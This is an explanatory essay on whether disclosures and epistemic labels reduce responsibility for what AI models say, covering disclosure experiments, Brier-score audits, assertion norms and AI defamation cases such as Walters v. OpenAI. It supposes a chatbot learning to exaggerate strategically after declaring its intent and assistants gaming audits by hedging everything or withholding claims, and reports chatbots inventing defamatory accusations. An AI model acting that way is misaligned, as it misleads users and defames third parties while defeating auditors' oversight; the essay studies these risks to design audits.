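A warning can also change what the speaker says. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Six jars held between $10 and $30 in coins. Advisers knew this range, examined each jar closely, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and guessed its value.

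Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The other figures are also averages and come from Cain's dissertation.

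| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

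Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seem to have moved further from the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly, and the fall in their earnings was just short of statistical significance.

The average guess in the disclosure group was almost exactly right, but individual errors were larger because the guesses varied more. If two people value an $18 jar at $10 and $26, their average is exactly right, but each is off by $8. The students also tended to underestimate the jars' value, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth by accident.

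Cain reports a second experiment designed to avoid this problem. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task on which advisers were more accurate. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand so that estimators would notice it. Among advisers with a conflict of interest, the average exaggeration rose from $31,351 without disclosure to $51,562 with it. With disclosure, estimators discounted the advice significantly more but still earned over a third less per house.

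Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that advisers deceived equally often with and without disclosure, and did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

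Some experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker review three lines of these experiments, in which advisers could build a reputation, clients could punish bad advice, or advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. They object that the experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and often gave advice outside it, which feedback then exposed. A real patient rarely learns whether a doctor's advice was biased or just unlucky. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable. It also suggests that disclosure works better when someone can check the advice.

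Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't exaggerate to compensate for its declared intent, because it had no information about who had seen the declaration. But a company could train a chatbot on conversations that follow a declaration and reward it for changing people's minds anyway. The chatbot could learn to exaggerate strategically without feeling guilt or relief from guilt. An auditor could check for this by asking the chatbot the same questions with and without a declaration. If the answers given with the declaration make stronger claims or leave out more contrary evidence, the company is using the declaration as permission to mislead.

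### What status notes make possible

Labelling unfinished ideas can still be useful. In the discussion of Raemon's proposal, the commenter WhySpace argued that an author who has just connected two ideas can write "Thought about it musingly" at the top and ask for help. Readers who want finished work can then skip the post, and others can help improve it. Another commenter, Fluttershy, pointed out that a note like "not confident" helps shy people join a discussion without seeming to demand attention.

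Critics who see an idea early can save its author a lot of work. The author can direct them to the weak step by writing "I'm sure about where drivers live, but I'm guessing that they wouldn't walk to a bus stop" instead of "This is all speculation," which doesn't show them where to look.

An author's response to criticism is a good test of whether a label was sincere. Someone who labels a traffic forecast as a guess should welcome a relevant study, because using the label invites that kind of help. If they instead reply "I said it was speculation" and keep repeating the forecast, they are using the label to avoid scrutiny.

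### An audit that blanket hedging can't win

A badly designed audit would encourage assistants to label claims as speculation to avoid scrutiny. Suppose auditors check 1,000 claims by an assistant and find that 800 are true. To avoid punishing honest guesses, they count only the false claims labelled "evidence synthesis" as errors. An assistant that labels its claims honestly might call 700 of them synthesis, of which 665 are true, and 300 speculation, of which 135 are true. The auditors would count 35 errors. If the assistant had labelled all 1,000 claims as speculation, they would count none.

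The auditors can fix this by attaching a probability to each label and using the Brier score. This is the measure that Igoe and colleagues used in biology: the average squared difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better. Suppose "synthesis" means a 95% chance of being true and "speculation" means 45%. The honest assistant's score is then:

- True synthesis: 665 × (1 − 0.95)² = 1.66
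- False synthesis: 35 × (0 − 0.95)² = 31.59
- True speculation: 135 × (1 − 0.45)² = 40.84
- False speculation: 165 × (0 − 0.45)² = 33.41

These add up to 107.5, and dividing by 1,000 claims gives a score of 0.1075. The assistant that calls everything speculation gets a total of 800 × 0.3025 + 200 × 0.2025 = 282.5, for a score of 0.2825. The table adds two other strategies.

| Strategy | Errors under the first rule | Brier score |
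|---|---|---|
| Sort honestly | 35 | 0.1075 |
| Call everything speculation (45%) | 0 | 0.2825 |
| Call everything synthesis (95%) | 200 | 0.1825 |
| Give every claim the same 80% | No labels to count | 0.1600 |

The last strategy is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims are true, but it scores worse than honest sorting because it doesn't separate stronger claims from weaker ones. An assistant's Brier score therefore depends on both how well calibrated its probabilities are and how well it separates its claims, and labeling every claim as speculation does badly on both.

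However, the score measures only confidence, so an assistant could swap the words "synthesis" and "speculation" on every claim, keep the same probabilities, and still score 0.1075. Giving each genre a fixed probability would also be wrong for many claims, since confidence varies within a genre. A better scheme would have the assistant state the genre and the probability separately. Auditors would then score the probabilities and check the genre against search records. They couldn't score recommendations, which have no outcome.

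An assistant can also improve its score by saying less. If the honest assistant dropped its 300 speculative claims, its score would improve from 0.1075 to 0.0475, but users might lose the guesses they most needed. Auditors should therefore choose the questions themselves and record which ones the assistant declines to answer.

Slanted selection of evidence is harder to catch. The assistant could leave out that many of the new bus passengers had previously walked or cycled and still have an excellent Brier score. Auditors would also need to check a sample of the answers labelled "evidence synthesis" against studies they had found themselves.

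## Whether a label reduces responsibility for what is said

An auditor's score measures how well an assistant sorts its claims, but not who is responsible when a labelled claim is false. Suppose a resident asks why the council is considering free buses, and the assistant replies, "This is speculation, but Councillor Reed may be taking money from the bus company," when Reed is innocent. Philosophers have long studied what speakers commit themselves to when they say something like this, and courts have begun to decide who is liable when an AI says it.

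### What an assertion requires

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that people should assert only what they know. A lottery example supports this rule. Someone who holds one of a million tickets and hasn't heard the result can say "I've almost certainly lost", but not "I've lost". The second statement is 99.9999% likely to be true, so even a very high probability doesn't seem to be enough to justify an assertion.

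Other philosophers prefer rules based on belief or evidence, which *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares. Under the belief rule, people should assert only what they believe, and under the justification rule, only what their evidence supports. Jennifer Lackey tests these rules with an imaginary teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. The teacher breaks the belief rule, and Williamson's too if knowledge requires belief, yet Lackey thinks she does nothing wrong. On Lackey's account, people should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason.

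An assistant that writes a claim from memory and attaches a review afterwards fails the last condition, even if the review makes the claim reasonable.

### What speculation and advocacy still require

A speaker who calls a claim speculation doesn't vouch that it is true, but still vouches that it is possible. If the assistant has just read an audit that cleared Reed, it can't honestly say that Reed "may" be taking money. So even under Williamson's strict rule, a speculator must know that the available evidence leaves the possibility open.

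Whether a speculator also needs a positive reason depends on who raised the subject. Someone asked to guess the number of coins in a jar can just name a number. Dorst and Mandelkern argue in *Good Guesses* (2022) that a good guess balances the chance of being right against how much it tells the listener. "Ridership will change by between −100% and +500%" is almost certain to be right but useless, and "It will rise by 12.4%" is informative but probably wrong, so the best guess may be "It will rise by 5% to 20%."

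The assistant speculated about Reed without being asked, though. The resident will assume that something prompted it to suggest bribery in particular. If nothing did, the sentence is misleading despite its label. An assistant that volunteers speculation should therefore have a reason for it, be able to give that reason, and mention any important evidence against the speculation.

The writer of a text labeled as advocacy is no longer responsible for its balance, but is still responsible for each factual statement in it. Similarly, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of fact to a court, though they can usually leave it to their opponent to raise unhelpful facts. When only one side appears before the judge, the same rule requires the lawyer to disclose all the important facts, including harmful ones.

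A conversation with a persuasive chatbot is like that one-sided hearing, since nobody is there to argue the other side. The bus operator's chatbot should therefore declare its purpose, avoid falsehoods, and mention the main evidence against free fares, or at least tell residents where to find it.

A resident who orders a one-sided essay for debating practice needs this protection less, because the assistant is closer to someone reading aloud than to someone giving an opinion. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models on this difference, using sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This sounds absurd as a sincere statement, but it makes sense if a pupil reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the second half as their own comment. When the models reasoned before answering, they accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often in the worksheet setting.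 Like the pupil reading the worksheet, the assistant doesn't vouch for the essay's conclusion, but it does vouch for the facts, since the resident intends to use them in a real debate.

### A speaker whose beliefs are in dispute

Zheng and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. If models have no beliefs, and knowledge requires belief, then every unhedged statement from an assistant would break Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows. A rule requiring evidence is easier to apply, because an outsider can examine the documents the assistant retrieved.

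The models' answers seem to follow the belief rule, at least for other speakers. When the researchers described someone whose evidence supported a claim but who believed the opposite, the models chose to have that person assert the belief. An assistant writing an evidence synthesis should instead assert what the evidence supports. However, the experiment involved an imaginary speaker, so it doesn't show how models treat their own sources.

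People can assign responsibility without settling what a model believes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a chatbot's incorrect statement that a passenger could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

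In American defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, courts also look for a responsible person or company. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a person suing an organisation must prove this state of mind in the people there who were responsible for the publication. A court can therefore consider what Google's staff knew without deciding whether its chatbot knows anything.

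According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for its output. Holding users responsible is reasonable when someone edits an essay and posts it on a forum, but much less so when they ask a factual question and have no way to tell that the answer is false.

Responsibility can also be divided between companies. The bus operator should be responsible for an instruction to promote free fares because it wrote the instruction. The developer is better able to prevent the model from inventing a bribery scandal, so it should bear more of the responsibility for that harm, unless the operator ignored known faults or supplied the false story.

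### What "in my opinion" leaves in place

In 1974, a fight at a school wrestling match in Ohio put several people in hospital. The home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it to the state's school athletic association and later in court. A newspaper columnist, Theodore Diadiun, then wrote that everyone at the match knew Milkovich had "lied at the hearing". Milkovich sued for defamation.

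The newspaper column at issue in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) appeared on the sports page under the words "TD Says". In a parallel case over the same column, Ohio's highest court held that this caption would show even a gullible reader that the column was opinion, and that readers expect exaggeration from sports writers. In *Milkovich*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the Constitution provides no separate exemption from defamation law for anything a writer calls opinion. It reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because both imply that the speaker knows facts that justify the accusation.

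The Court added that even when a speaker gives reasons for an opinion, it can imply something false if the stated facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker assesses them badly. Suppose the assistant writes, "In my opinion Reed is corrupt, because she met the bus company's director four times." If all four meetings were public hearings, leaving that out makes them seem to support a false accusation.

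Many opinions remain protected. A statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before anyone can win damages for it, at least when suing the media. Readers must also be able to take it as stating an actual fact. The Court's example of a protected opinion is that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. Similarly, the assistant could call Reed's transport policy foolish, or urge the council to scrap fares, without implying a false fact about anyone.

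The Court also noted that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways: Jones may not have lied, or the speaker may not really think so. Similarly, when an assistant labels a claim about Reed as speculation, the claim may be false, and so may the suggestion that the assistant had some reason to make it. Defamation cases usually depend on whether the accusation is false, but an insincere opinion can help prove malice.

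In dissent, Justice William Brennan accepted most of the Court's general rules but thought the column was plainly conjecture. Diadiun had attended the match and the association's hearing but not the court hearing, and his column said that Milkovich and a colleague "apparently" had their story polished by the time of the court hearing. Brennan argued that readers could tell Diadiun's facts from his guesses. He also thought conjecture is valuable because it can pressure people who know more to come forward.

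The majority had the better reading of this column, because one "apparently" did little to soften the later claim that every impartial observer "knows in his heart" that the men lied. But Brennan's test is a good one for AI answers, because it depends on whether readers can tell which claims are guesses. Neither a caption over the whole column nor a single label above a long answer could show them that.

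### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT described a different case that didn't exist. According to the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT's summary described the foundation's founder suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post. ChatGPT also generated the full text of the made-up complaint.

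Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, without a trial. The court gave three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts.
- **No fault.** Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice, which the court required because it considered him a public figure.
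- **No damages he could recover.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he hadn't asked for the retraction that Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages.

Warnings mattered most to the question of what ChatGPT's output meant. OpenAI had repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could be wrong. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) describes two more specific warnings that Riehl received from ChatGPT: that it couldn't open his link to the complaint, and that the lawsuit was newer than its training data. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT produced false information, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

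The ruling therefore doesn't show that a general notice alone would have been enough. OpenAI would have won even without a finding about what readers understood, because Walters's claim also failed on fault and damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat such claims, there would be little point in bringing them.

Walters's lawyers had argued that OpenAI must have known it was spreading falsehoods because it constantly warned of false output. They compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" The court rejected the argument because knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is probably false. In its discussion of negligence, the court added that holding OpenAI liable for every error, however careful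 it had been, would make it impossible to operate ChatGPT.

The gossip comparison still has some force. A gossip who warns every listener can ruin someone's reputation, even if each listener is left with only slight doubts about that person. Walters was a weak test of this because the accusation reached only one journalist, who was sceptical.

### Later cases

Section 230, the American law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect AI companies. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that it doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates. Courts have treated warnings differently since Walters v. OpenAI, partly because the later cases were at different stages of litigation.

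| | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich publishers v. Google | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Stage | After the parties had gathered evidence | Request for an interim order | Before the parties had gathered evidence |
| Effect of warnings | Helped OpenAI | Did not protect Google | Not yet decided |
| Result | OpenAI won | Google had to stop making the claims | The case continued |

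In the Munich case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and that Google planned to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court held Google directly liable for the false statements. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of links to other people's pages.

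The German court rejected Google's argument that people could investigate further and verify the answer, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that the court also found that a notice telling users to check the information was insufficient. The different remedies may explain some of the contrast with the Georgia case. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that anyone was careless, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault.

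In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI allegedly made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google's defense relied on the Walters decision and its own warnings. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She had no evidence of how Google had worded the warnings, how prominent they were, or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

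Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them, he would have evidence that the company knew about a particular problem, which Walters lacked. But at this stage the judge had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

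One of those allegations was based on the chatbot's own output, which supposedly stated that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was trusting an AI he had accused of constantly making things up. Adams thought the figure could be right. Google's records would be much better evidence, because models' accounts of their own work are unreliable.

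Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck then advised Meta on AI bias. Because they settled, the case ended without a ruling on whether warnings reduce a company's responsibility for what its chatbot says.

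Tedone leaves open whether courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight. As people come to trust AI more, it may become harder to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't take an answer as fact. In England and Wales, a claimant must also show serious harm to their reputation, which would be difficult if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it.

### General warnings and labels on particular claims

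The notice "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to an answer about the capital of France and an accusation of embezzlement. A new user can learn from it that these systems invent things, but after that it adds almost nothing, because it never changes. Following it means checking everything, which few people do. The reasonable reader in defamation law is more careful. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the court in Walters assumed a reader with "time for reflection".

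A company can also write a general notice once and cite it in response to any complaint, so the notice protects the company more than it informs the reader. ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open Riehl's link was much more useful because it gave him a specific reason to distrust a summary of that lawsuit and showed him what to look up.

But a specific warning can also show that the assistant should have left something out. If the software records that it never opened the lawsuit document, it has no basis for describing the accusations. "I couldn't open this, so I can't summarise it" would have served Riehl better than an invented complaint with an accurate label.

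Warnings in AI models' medical answers have become rare. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released since 2022 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. It counted a disclaimer only if the answer acknowledged that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count on its own.

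| | Earliest models tested | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% with a disclaimer (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% with a disclaimer (2023) | 1.05% |

The decline in disclaimers is not necessarily a loss for readers. The researchers counted statements about what the AI is, which can be as uninformative as a notice on every page. They didn't count sentences such as "I can't tell from this photo whether the mole has changed", which would help a patient more. The decline would be harmless if companies had replaced the old disclaimers with specific doubts, but the researchers didn't test for that. If the companies removed the disclaimers without replacing them and kept terms of use that make users responsible, patients lost a reminder while the companies kept their legal protection.

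### Should an accurate label reduce liability?

The best argument for reducing liability is that people often need a guess. A parent whose child has a rash at midnight may want to know what it could be, even though nobody has examined the child. If a company were as liable for "This might be a viral rash, but I can't rule out something serious" as for a confident diagnosis, it would probably make its assistant refuse to answer. Companies would also have more reason to improve their labels if accurate ones reduced their liability.

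Without some protection, specific labels could increase a company's legal risk. Suppose the assistant recorded a 20% chance that the claim about Reed was true and published the claim anyway. Reed's lawyers could present that figure as evidence of recklessness. A company worried about this might stop measuring confidence or hide its doubts from users. Courts could discourage that by treating an accurate label as evidence of care, except when the claim is so damaging and poorly supported that nobody should have published it.

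The main argument against letting a label reduce responsibility is that the label reaches the reader, while the harm may fall on someone else. The parent can respond to a warning by calling a doctor, but Reed never sees the warning and can't stop the resident from repeating the accusation without it. If 1,000 people read the claim and the label cut the number who believed it from 600 to 300, the harm to Reed would be reduced, but 300 people would still think she takes bribes. If labels automatically protected companies, a company would also benefit from labelling everything speculation.

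An accurate label should therefore reduce liability to the reader more than liability to the person the answer describes. To benefit from the label, the company should have to show that it appeared beside the claim, that users saw it, and that the assistant had a reason for the claim and withheld no important evidence against it. For someone in Reed's position, the label might reduce the damages if fewer people believed the accusation, but it shouldn't end the case.

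Even that limited protection should end once the company has good evidence that the claim is false. If Reed sends it the audit that cleared her, the company should correct the answer, because the assistant can no longer honestly say that she "may" be taking money.
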